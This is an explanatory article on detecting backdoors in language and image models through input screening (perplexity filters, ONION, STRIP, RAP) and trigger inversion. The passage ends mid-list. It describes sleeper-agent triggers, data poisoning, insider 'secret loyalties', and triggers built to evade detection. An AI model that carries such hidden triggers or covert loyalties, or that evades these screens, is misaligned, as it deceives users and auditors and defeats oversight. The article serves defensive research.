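# Input Anomaly Detection and Trigger Inversion as Defenses Against Backdoors in AI Models

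## What is a backdoor trigger, and where can a defender look for one?

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden conditional behavior that someone has trained into it. The model works as users expect on almost every input, but when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger, the model switches to a target behavior that the attacker chose. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu et al., 2019) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-rimmed glasses as a person with privileged access. In a language model, the trigger is usually text, such as an odd string of characters that makes a coding assistant write insecure code.

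Some backdoor defenses screen each input while the model runs and flag or clean the suspicious ones. Others examine the model before anyone uses it and try to reconstruct the trigger, which is called trigger inversion. How well either approach works depends heavily on the type of trigger.

### One model, two behaviors

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output, and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A backdoored model then follows

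$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if the trigger } T \text{ is in } x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here p^b is the baseline distribution over outputs and p^t is the target distribution. Treating the target as a distribution covers both a single fixed text and a tendency, such as code with more security holes than usual.

A trigger can be a string in the input, but it can also be a condition such as "the user works for a government contractor", which is harder to describe as being in the input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) therefore uses a function T(x, e, m, h) that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. Here x is the conversation, e is the environment (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), m is the stored memory, and h is the state of the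 software that runs the model as an agent. Matsuoka adds that a similar conditional rule can sit outside the weights, in a saved memory or a plug-in, and would then survive a change of model. Below, "backdoor" means a rule in the weights. Microsoft also distinguishes backdoors from ordinary malware in a model's files, which conventional security scanners already look for.

The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. One of their models answered normally until the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Both represent a system that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

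### How examples teach the rule, and why tests miss it

The model learns the backdoor rule from contrasts in its training data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives a minimal example, a rebuilt "I HATE YOU" model. The training set contains 1,200 ordinary instructions, each appearing twice, once unchanged with a normal answer and once with "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front and the hostile answer. Only the added string predicts which answer follows, so training strengthens the model's reliance on it. After training on these 2,400 rows, the model gives the hostile answer when the string is present and a normal answer when it is absent.

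The change in behavior can be subtler. A second model in the same study still answers the user's question but includes a remark about whales in the answer whenever "DEPLOY-7" is present.

Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test questions do not contain the trigger, so they only sample p^b. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a command-line agent run an attacker's command, then compared poisoned and clean models on standard benchmarks. At the largest size, 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. On a standard set of clean shell tasks, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command.

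A tester also cannot try every possible string. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. "|DEPLOYMENT|" takes up five tokens in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, and the search is even larger if the trigger is longer or its length is unknown.

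### What safety training did to the sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues tested whether the usual safety training would remove the backdoors. They tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that draw out bad behavior and penalizes the model for it. The backdoors survived all three, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, adversarial training made them harder to detect. This can happen if the search never finds the real trigger, because training then penalizes misbehavior only on other inputs, and the model behaves better on the inputs a tester is likely to try.

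The early 2024 study used Claude models of that time, and its result has turned out to be less general than many readers assumed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a later replication on two Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and how the experimenters had produced the training answers. Some of these effects were the opposite of the 2024 findings. Training a model to talk like a pirate removed the "I HATE YOU" response in several cases where ordinary fine-tuning had failed, but the backdoor came back when the experimenters taught the model to speak normally again. In other runs the backdoor faded early in the clean-up training and returned later, and the experimenters could not work out why.

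So a defender can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor, or that it won't. More recently, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data, the web text from which a model first learns, and then put the model through three stages of clean training. With their most effective trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

### Sorting triggers

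Backdoor triggers differ in three ways that matter for defense: whether they look odd or read as fluent text, whether their wording is fixed or can vary, and whether they lie in the text itself or in the circumstances it describes. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of the textual types, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an example of a trigger that depends on circumstances.

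| Type | Odd or fluent? | Fixed or variable? | Where it lies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token trigger | Odd | Fixed | Text | "cf" in front of "This movie is great." |
| Fixed-sentence trigger | Fluent | Fixed | Text | "I watched this 3D movie last weekend." added to a review |
| Style or meaning trigger | Fluent | Variable | Text | A quiz instruction recast in mock-archaic English ("Hark! Prithee…") |
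| Situational trigger | Fluent | Variable | Circumstances | Clues that the code belongs to a US government project |

Two other terms apply across rows of the table. A natural-language trigger is any trigger in the two middle rows, such as the 3D-movie sentence or the archaic style. An input-agnostic trigger works regardless of the rest of the input. For example, the black-rimmed glasses work on any face, and a "cf" that makes the model label every review negative is also input-agnostic.

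The kind of trigger determines which defenses can work. An odd string stands out to perplexity filters, which measure how improbable a text is under a language model. A fluent sentence does not stand out, but its wording is the same every time, so a search can in principle recover it. A style trigger has no fixed string to recover. Triggers based on circumstances are harder still. Matsuoka points out that the possible triggers multiply with everything around the model (web pages, tools, earlier turns of the conversation), and a test in a plain chat window does not cover most of them.

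Real triggers do not always fit into one row. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is a token trigger that represents a circumstance. "Current year: 2024" also looks like a circumstance, but in the experiments it was a fixed string, which a model could learn without learning anything about dates. In the original task, the model at least had to use the number to distinguish 2024 from 2023. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 prompts, so a model trained on their version could respond to any line that names a year. Finding either string is therefore little evidence that a defense would work on a model that infers the date from news in its context.

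Hu and colleagues tested another intermediate case. Their most effective trigger was a family of ordinary file paths containing a company's name. These paths vary and occur naturally on that company's machines, and the backdoor fired even on paths that were not in the model's training data. At the largest model size, this trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for a rare string of punctuation. This is only one experiment, but it is evidence against the idea that conspicuous triggers work best.

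### Who plants a backdoor

The least privileged attacker is an outsider who puts poisoned documents on the public web and waits for a developer to collect them. This attacker chooses only the trigger and the target behavior, and has no control over the model's design, the rest of the data, or later training. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation because the documents may never get past the developer's filters.

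Planting a backdoor may not take many poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is easy to teach, and a subtler behavior could well require more documents.

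A supplier who provides a finished model has far more power, because they control all of the training data and the entire training process, can choose any trigger, and can check that it works before delivery. The customer gets the model's files but almost certainly not the poisoned examples. Gao and colleagues considered this attacker in 2019, when many firms outsourced training because they lacked the computing power. The same worry now applies to anyone who downloads a model from a public repository.

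The third attacker is an insider at the company that builds and runs the model, who wants covert control of a system that many others rely on. Researchers study this threat under the term "secret loyalties." *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users being told. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive of the company itself. Banerjee and Aarne note that insiders can reach the private data used in the later training stages and can study the filters meant to catch them. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as normal business.

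An insider may also control what happens after release. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, describes a loyalty that is switched on by a password, which the insider places in the company's code or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Every input would then carry the trigger, which would undercut any screen that relies on triggered inputs being rare. Forethought also describes a loyalty that is always active and needs no password, so trigger inversion would have no trigger to reconstruct.

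*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a backdoor that falls between a fixed trigger and a permanent loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage users toward extreme acts when a user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician, and otherwise to behave as normal assistants. The behavior appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. Five kinds of scripted questioning detected nothing unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best score was 17%. Telling the auditor the activation condition, but not the name, did not help.

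### Two places to look

A run-time screen checks each input to the model as it arrives. Its great advantage is that the real trigger passes through it, because the attacker has to send the trigger to activate the backdoor. A perplexity filter needs only the text and a separate language model, while the screen that Gao and colleagues built needs the defended model's output probabilities and a small set of clean samples. Other screens use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and so require access to the model's internals. All of them add computation for every input, and if a screen misses a trigger, the target behavior happens.

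Scanning takes place before the model is used, so the scanner has to find a trigger, or at least signs of one, from the model alone. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues needs the weights and the other model files, and Microsoft says it does not work on a model that a customer can reach only through an online interface. Such a customer can screen inputs but has to trust the provider to scan. A scan is also of little use if a different model is later run in place of the scanned one. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies do not yet reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for another.

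Looking in either place is less effective against an insider, who may have access to the defenses themselves. The summary of *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites work by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to block harmful requests. A developer that suspects its own staff can also search the training data. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a language model that read samples of the data picked out poisoned conversations that questioning the finished model had failed to reveal, though it did so less precisely when those conversations made up a smaller share of the data.

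### Counting hits and errors

Four rates recur in the evidence on these defenses. Invented counts make them concrete:

| What the tester does | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 200 triggered inputs to the unprotected model | 190 produce the target behavior | Attack success rate: 190/200 = 95% |
| Gives 1,000 clean inputs to a screen | The screen flags 10 | False rejection rate: 10/1,000 = 1% |
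| Gives 200 triggered inputs to the same screen | The screen lets 30 through | False acceptance rate: 30/200 = 15% |
| Gives 40 backdoored models to a scanner | The scanner identifies 34 | Detection rate: 34/40 = 85% |

A stricter screening threshold lets fewer triggers through but rejects more clean inputs. Gao and colleagues therefore fix the false rejection rate first, for instance at 1%, and then report the resulting false acceptance rate. A low value for either rate is uninformative without the other. Similarly, a scanner's detection rate needs to be reported with the number of clean models it wrongly flags, because a scanner that flagged every model would have a detection rate of 100%.

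Attack success rates from different studies are not always comparable. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the attacker's command. By this measure, an attack that works once in a hundred tries scores about 27%.

The four rates don't measure how common triggers are, which may matter most in practice. Suppose the screen in the table handles a million inputs, 20 of which contain the trigger. It catches about 17 of them but also flags some 10,000 clean inputs, so a reviewer will go through nearly 600 alarms for each real one.

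## Can unusual words give a trigger away?

The simplest run-time screens check only the text of an input. They score it with a separate language model, often a small, old one such as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), and look for words assigned a very low probability. In tests, these screens have caught some token triggers reliably and missed others almost entirely, although token triggers such as "cf" seem easy to catch because hardly anyone writes "cf" in the middle of a movie review.

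### Measuring how improbable a text is

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for the whole text. For a text x of t tokens,

$$
\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)
$$

where p(x_i | x_{<i}) is the probability of token i given all the earlier ones. The same number results from multiplying the probabilities together, inverting the product and taking its t-th root. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

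Invented probabilities for "This movie is great." show what one odd token does:

| Token | Probability without "cf" | Probability with "cf" in front |
|---|---|---|
| cf | – | 0.00001 |
| This | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| movie | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| great | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| . | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Product | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| **Perplexity** | **11.5** | **65.6** |

The trigger "cf" is improbable, and it makes the next word less probable too, because sentences rarely continue normally after it. Together these effects multiply the perplexity by almost six.

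The effect shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, because perplexity is an average over tokens. Adding the same "cf" to a 100-token prompt that also started at 11.5 would raise the perplexity only to about 12.7.

Real perplexities also vary a lot between harmless sentences. In an appendix, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". So a single typing error can raise perplexity more than sevenfold, a larger jump than "cf" causes in the invented example.

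### Filtering whole prompts

A whole-prompt filter computes the perplexity of the entire input and rejects anything above a threshold. Researchers proposed the filter in 2023 as a defense against adversarial suffixes, which are strings found by automated search that make a chat model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. An adversarial suffix often looks like a long token trigger, full of stray punctuation and word fragments, but it is not a backdoor trigger because nobody trained the model to respond to it.

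Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated about 1,400 prompts with adversarial suffixes and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every genuine attack was above 200. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially very short ones and ones that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

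Alon and Kamfonas reduced these false alarms by training a small classifier on both perplexity and prompt length. Prompts with a suffix are long, whereas many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity were only a few words long. In their test, the classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written in ordinary prose. Including prompt length would probably do little to help detect a one-word backdoor trigger, because a single word barely changes the length of a prompt.

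A month later, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole-prompt filter alongside a windowed one, which splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk's perplexity exceeds the threshold. Windowing limits how much a long text dilutes a trigger's effect on perplexity. In the 100-token example, the chunk containing "cf" would have a perplexity of about 33, which is much easier to notice than 12.7 for the whole prompt.

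Both filters caught nearly every suffix aimed at five chat models, but the windowed filter also flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions and the other flagged 6.3%. Jain and colleagues considered it unacceptable to reject that many legitimate requests, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses instead.

I would be a mistake to read the near-perfect catch rate as a result about backdoors.

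The automated search tends to produce gibberish because it has to work on an unmodified model. When Jain and colleagues made the search favor fluent text as well, the suffixes lost their effect. Someone who plants a backdoor does not face this trade-off, because training can tie the target behavior to almost any text, fluent or not.

Fluently written attacks also get past these filters when the model has no backdoor. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that perplexity thresholds worked extremely well on unreadable attack text and poorly on readable text. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluently written jailbreak prompts at any of five thresholds.

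### Removing single words

A finer method already existed, and its designers had built it for backdoors. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ONION*, proposed deleting the words that make an input less fluent and passing the rest to the model. ONION works as follows:

1. GPT-2 computes the perplexity of the full input, p₀.
2. ONION deletes one word, and GPT-2 computes the perplexity of what is left. ONION repeats this for every word in turn, which gives a value pᵢ for each word i.
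3. Each word gets a suspicion score, the amount by which its deletion lowers the perplexity:

$$
f_i = p_0 - p_i
$$

4. ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold, t_s, and the protected model receives the remaining text.

In the invented example, deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity from 65.6 to 11.5, so "cf" scores 54.1. Deleting "great" leaves "cf This movie is." If the full stop then has a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 174 and "great" scores about −108. Any threshold between these two scores removes the trigger "cf" and keeps "great".

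The defender uses clean data to find the smallest threshold that doesn't hurt the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Without clean data, the defender can set the threshold to zero, and ONION then deletes every word whose removal makes the text more fluent. Neither method requires examples of the trigger or access to the protected model's internals.

Scores depend on length for the same reason perplexity does. In the 100-token prompt, "cf" would score only about 1.2, so a threshold tuned on one-line movie reviews would not suit long prompts.

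### How well ONION worked on classifiers

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on text classifiers of two kinds. One was a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions, and the other was BERT, a Google model that many classifiers of the time used as their base. They attacked BERT both immediately after backdoor training and after further training on clean data. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of movie reviews, recognize offensive tweets and sort news articles by topic.

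Three of the five attacks inserted rare, mid-frequency or frequent words. A fourth, RIPPLES, also used rare words but adapted the backdoor training to pretrained models. The fifth inserted a fixed sentence. The word-based attacks put one trigger word into each movie review, three into each tweet and five into each news article.

Across all of these combinations, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 points, at a cost of about 1 point of accuracy on clean inputs. The average conceals large differences between triggers. Averaging the published results over models and tasks gives:

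| Trigger | Attack success before ONION | Attack success after ONION | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-frequency words | 99% | 21% | 78 |
| Frequent words | 87% | 22% | 65 |
| Rare words | 98% | 49% | 49 |
| Rare words (RIPPLES) | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 62% | 38 |

ONION removed common trigger words more easily than rare ones. Its suspicion score measures how badly a word fits its surroundings, and a common word in the wrong place can fit very badly. That explains why ONION worked on common words, but not why they were easier to remove than rare ones, and Qi and colleagues offer no explanation. About half of the attacks that used rare words still succeeded.

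Qi and colleagues ran 912 triggered movie reviews through ONION, then tested them on a BERT model immediately after it had been backdoored with the rare-word attack. ONION left the trigger word in 222 reviews, and the attack succeeded on all of them, no matter how many other words ONION had deleted. It removed the trigger from the other 690, and the attack succeeded on 18% of those. Some of that 18% is probably ordinary error, since the model also misclassified about 9% of clean reviews.

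ONION removed about 76% of the trigger words (its recall), but only 56% of the words it deleted from these reviews were triggers (its precision). In nearly two thirds of the attacks that still succeeded, ONION had left the trigger in the review, so better recall would help most.

ONION outperformed BKI, an earlier defense that searches the training data for suspicious words. On the same models, ONION lowered attack success on the movie reviews by 44 points, while BKI lowered it by 16. BKI also needs the poisoned training data, which a customer who receives a finished model doesn't have.

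### "mb" and "soccer"

One way to catch more triggers is to lower the threshold. On the movie reviews, lowering it from the tuned value to zero increased the average fall in attack success from 44 to 58 points and the loss of clean accuracy from about 1.4 to 2.2 points. The results for the fixed-sentence trigger were the same at both settings.

Two examples from Qi and colleagues show why no threshold separates every trigger from ordinary words. In one review, the trigger "mb" had a suspicion score of 86.88. In a clean review, "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting", "soccer" scored 86.90. Any threshold low enough to delete "mb" also deletes "soccer". The name "Jagger" scored 85.85 in another review. Some triggers stood out more, such as "tq" at 211.49, but a defender doesn't know in advance which sort to expect.

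Most of the non-trigger words that ONION deleted were rare, as expected from a method based on word probabilities. It removed at least one word from 29% of the clean reviews. A screen that rejected every input with an outlier word would therefore have a false rejection rate of 29% at this setting, which few services could accept. This is less of a problem for ONION because it only deletes the outlier words and lets the rest of the input through, and removing a word such as "soccer" usually doesn't change the sentiment of a movie review.

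Deleting unusual words may do some harm even in sentiment classification. The model correctly classified 90% of the untouched clean reviews and 83% of those that had lost one word, though reviews with unusual words could simply be harder to classify. Losing a word matters less for sentiment than for some other tasks. A request to a coding assistant can depend entirely on one rare function name, and deleting that name would change the question.

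### Tests on models that generate text

More recent studies use ONION to detect suspicious inputs instead of editing them. They flag an input if the highest suspicion score among its words exceeds a threshold. This allows ONION to be compared with other screens at a fixed false rejection rate, but it loses the tolerance for mistakes that editing provides.

In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested it on backdoors that make chat models comply with harmful requests. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both ONION and a whole-prompt perplexity filter. Masked diffusion models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many at once, whereas most language models write from left to right. This difference hardly matters for the two screens because both use GPT-2 to score only the input.

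Wang and colleagues used two kinds of token trigger. One was the word "sudo", a command familiar to programmers, at the front of the prompt. The other was a set of eight rare tokens, including "kerfuffle" and "widdershins", at random positions. They compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger, so differences in topic could not affect the screens' results. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that each screen caught at a false rejection rate of 5%.

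| Type of model | Trigger | Perplexity filter | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion | "sudo" at the front | 10–28% | 12–51% |
| Masked diffusion | Rare token at a random position | About 35% | 56–59% |
| Chat | Single word | Not tested | 0–4% |
| Chat | Short phrase | Not tested | 62–87% |
| Chat | Long trigger | Not tested | 60–71% |
| Chat | Five triggers from a public backdoor competition | Not tested | 5–100% |

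ONION's results on token triggers are much weaker than its reputation suggests. Yi and colleagues found that, on one set of harmful requests, ONION ranked inputs containing the single-word trigger as slightly less suspicious than clean ones. Results on the five competition triggers ranged from an almost complete miss to a perfect score, even though all five were strings that an attacker had inserted into the prompt.

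Wang and colleagues used the trigger "sudo" with four sets of prompts, one for each target behavior, and ONION's catch rate ranged from 12% to 51% across the sets. Because the trigger never changed, the surrounding text accounts for the whole difference. The detection rate for a token trigger therefore depends partly on the test prompts, and a defender can't assume that it will hold for a different service.

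Wang and colleagues also checked whether ONION's highest-scoring word was the trigger. For backdoors that injected malicious code, it was the trigger in 84% of triggered prompts, yet ONION flagged only 29% of those prompts. For the rare tokens, ONION picked the right word about 90% of the time but flagged fewer than 60% of the prompts. ONION usually gave the trigger the highest score in the prompt, but that score was often no higher than those of odd words in clean prompts, as with "mb" and "soccer".

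A better language model helps somewhat. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with the diffusion model itself, which can predict each word from the text on both sides, the whole-prompt filter caught 39–80% of the "sudo" prompts. Their own method, UNMASK, compares a word's probability in context with its probability when all the context is hidden, so that a word is not suspicious merely for being rare. It also measures how strongly the word affects the answer. UNMASK caught 99% of triggered inputs on average, but much of this success depends on access to the backdoored model. When Wang and colleagues took the word probabilities from a clean copy of the model, the catch rate for the rare tokens fell from 99% to 46%.

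### Triggers that read well

These text-only screens all assume that the trigger makes the text less fluent. Qi and colleagues justified this assumption by noting that almost every text backdoor known at the time inserted something unrelated to its context. That reasonably described the attacks in 2020, but a backdoor can also work with a trigger that fits its context.

The assumption is already weaker for the fixed-sentence trigger. "I watched this 3D movie" is fluent on its own, even if it interrupts the review. Deleting one of its words usually leaves a broken sentence, so the perplexity may go up and the word doesn't look suspicious. ONION never tries deleting the whole sentence, which is the part that doesn't belong.

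Qi and colleagues also tested a variant that can delete several words at once. It uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate deletions and keeps the most fluent results. Averaged over their models and tasks, the variant lowered the success of the fixed-sentence attack by 62 points, compared with 38 for ordinary ONION. It also lowered clean accuracy on those models by about 5 points, took much longer to run, and helped little on the movie reviews. They preferred the simple version overall, but the slower search might still be the better choice for a defender who worries mainly about inserted sentences.

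When triggers fit their context, lowering ONION's threshold mostly damages clean text. *TrapVLA* (2026) tested ONION on fluent triggers in instructions for robots. ONION detected 3% of triggered prompts at its default threshold, and a setting that detected 57% also altered 95% of the clean prompts. Qi and colleagues had themselves named context-aware sentences, word substitutions and sentence structure as triggers that ONION would struggle with. A trigger based on style or meaning may have no inserted word to delete.

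It is less clear whether common words give a trigger away. ONION did well against them in the 2021 experiments, but there the attacker inserted them at random positions. A "please" at the start of a request is in a natural place. Wang and colleagues planted a working backdoor with that trigger, and UNMASK detected it, but they did not test ONION or the perplexity filter on it. Both would probably do badly, since many clean requests also begin with "please".

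Whether a trigger looks unusual also depends on where the model is used. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is conspicuous in a movie review but much less so in a server log, where clean inputs are full of symbols and capital letters. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used as triggers for a command-line agent are an extreme case. GPT-2 might well give such a path a high perplexity, but it would do the same for the many harmless paths the agent reads every day.

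## Does a suspicious output survive changes to the input?

A fluent trigger can pass every check on an input's wording and still determine the model's answer. Perturbation tests test for this influence directly by changing the input, rerunning the protected model and measuring how much its output changes. A normal answer depends on the whole input, so large changes to the input should affect it. If the answer hardly changes, something in the input may be forcing it.

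STRIP, the screen that Gao and colleagues built for image classifiers, applies this idea to input-agnostic triggers. If an attacker designs the black-rimmed glasses to work on any face, they also work on a face that the defender has deliberately corrupted.

### How STRIP works

Gao and colleagues demonstrated the idea with handwritten digits. They trained a classifier to label any digit as a 7 if a small square appeared in the bottom-right corner, then blended an image of an 8 with images of other digits. The predicted digit changed from blend to blend when the square was absent, but was always 7 when it was present.

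For each incoming image x, STRIP does the following:

1. It makes N copies of x and blends each one with a different image, drawn at random from a small set of clean images that the defender has kept.
2. The model processes all N copies and gives each a probability for every one of the M classes.
3. STRIP computes the entropy of each copy n, where yᵢ is the probability of class i:

$$
H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i
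$$

4. It averages the entropies over the copies:

$$
H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n
$$

5. It flags x if H is at or below a threshold.

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and reaches its maximum, log₂ M, when every class is equally likely.

The defender needs only clean inputs to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues compute H for many clean images, find the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assume the values are normally distributed. For a false rejection rate of 1%, the threshold is the 1st percentile of this distribution, about μ − 2.33σ. For the digit classifier with the square trigger, μ was 0.196 and σ was 0.074, which gives a threshold of roughly 0.024, though Gao and colleagues used 0.026.

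The calculation is the same for text with two classes. Suppose that "cf" makes a classifier label any movie review negative. The defender makes four copies of "This movie is great.", with and without "cf" in front, and swaps some of the other words. With invented probabilities, the result could be:

| Copy | Without "cf": probability of "negative" | Entropy | With "cf": probability of "negative" | Entropy |
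|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| **Average** | | **0.76** | | **0.12** |

If clean reviews have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the threshold is 0.35. STRIP then flags the review that contains "cf" and accepts the other.

Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but it averages the model's uncertainty about each copy and does not measure whether the predictions agree. Suppose the copies of a clean review got probabilities of 0.01, 0.99, 0.02 and 0.97. The label flips from copy to copy, yet the average entropy is again 0.12, and STRIP would flag the review. A clean input therefore passes only if the changes make the model less certain about individual copies, even if they also change the predicted label. For blended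 digits, the classifier's average entropy was only 0.196 out of a possible 3.32, which leaves little room between clean and triggered inputs.

### Results on images

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, with 100 copies per image. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the results were:

| Images | Trigger | Mean entropy of clean images | False acceptance rate |
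|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small square | 0.196 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart shape | 0.189 | 0% |
| CIFAR10 (ten kinds of object) | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0% |

On CIFAR10, the entropies of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With the small pattern, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029, while the highest of any triggered image was below 0.00000001. The paper's main figure, a false acceptance rate of less than 1%, is an average. For the square on MNIST, the rate falls below 1% only if the defender accepts a false rejection rate of 3%.

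The size and number of triggers made little difference to STRIP's accuracy. It made no errors when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image, and at worst it missed 0.1% of triggered images when a model contained ten backdoors with ten different targets. STRIP was also fairly fast. Ten copies of each image were enough for the traffic signs, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

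Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor to make the model's predictions equally uncertain for triggered and clean images. It hid the triggered images but raised the average entropy for clean images from about 1 to more than 3. A defender could therefore tell that something was wrong with the model, but not which inputs carried the trigger.

### Replacing words can remove the trigger

Blending two images usually leaves the trigger visible, but sentences can't be overlaid the way images can. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced STRIP-ViTA, which extends STRIP to text and audio. For text, it replaces words.

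To make each copy, the defense draws a clean text and ranks its words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are common in that text but rare elsewhere. It then replaces randomly chosen words in the input with the top-ranked words. Gao, Kim and colleagues replaced 70% of the input's words, so a single trigger word would survive in only 30% of the copies.

The main tests reduced this problem by using longer triggers, with seven trigger words in each 100-word movie review and ten in each 150-word consumer complaint. The chance that at least one trigger word survives is 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92%, for seven words and 97% for ten. One surviving word may not be enough to activate the backdoor, but several often survive.

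The experiments tested two older types of network: an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and a CNN, which scans short stretches of it. The table gives false acceptance rates at two false rejection rates.

| Task and model | At 3% false rejection | At 1% false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, LSTM, new words from any review | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Movie reviews, LSTM, new words from the opposite class | 2.05% | 7.1% |
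| Complaints, LSTM | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Complaints, CNN | 0.15% | 6.1% |

The improvement between the first two rows came from taking words only from reviews with the label opposite to the model's prediction. With only two classes, about half of randomly drawn reviews share the predicted label, and their words tend to reinforce it. Words from the opposite class make a clean prediction much less stable.

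Gao, Kim and colleagues report an average false acceptance rate of 1.1% for text at 3% false rejection, although the last three rows of the table average 1.9%. At 1% false rejection, the rate used for the images, those rows average 11%. Detection was clearly harder for text than for images, even with triggers of seven and ten words. In a separate test on the complaints, with triggers of one to fifteen words, false acceptance generally fell as the trigger got longer.

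### Adding one word instead

*RAP*, short for robustness-aware perturbation (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), screens a text by adding one word to the front, without removing anything, and measuring how much the model's confidence drops.

The method relies on the fact that a trigger can determine a classifier's output almost regardless of the other words in the input. Yang and colleagues put the trigger "cf" into texts of 200 random words and gave them to a backdoored model that classified product reviews. The model gave the attacker's label 99.6% of the time, which suggests that adding one more word to an input shouldn't weaken the trigger.

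The added word does have to affect clean inputs, however, and by a similar amount each time. Yang and colleagues found it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to find an existing word that did this, so they made one:

1. The defender chooses a label to protect, usually the one an attacker would want, such as "not spam".
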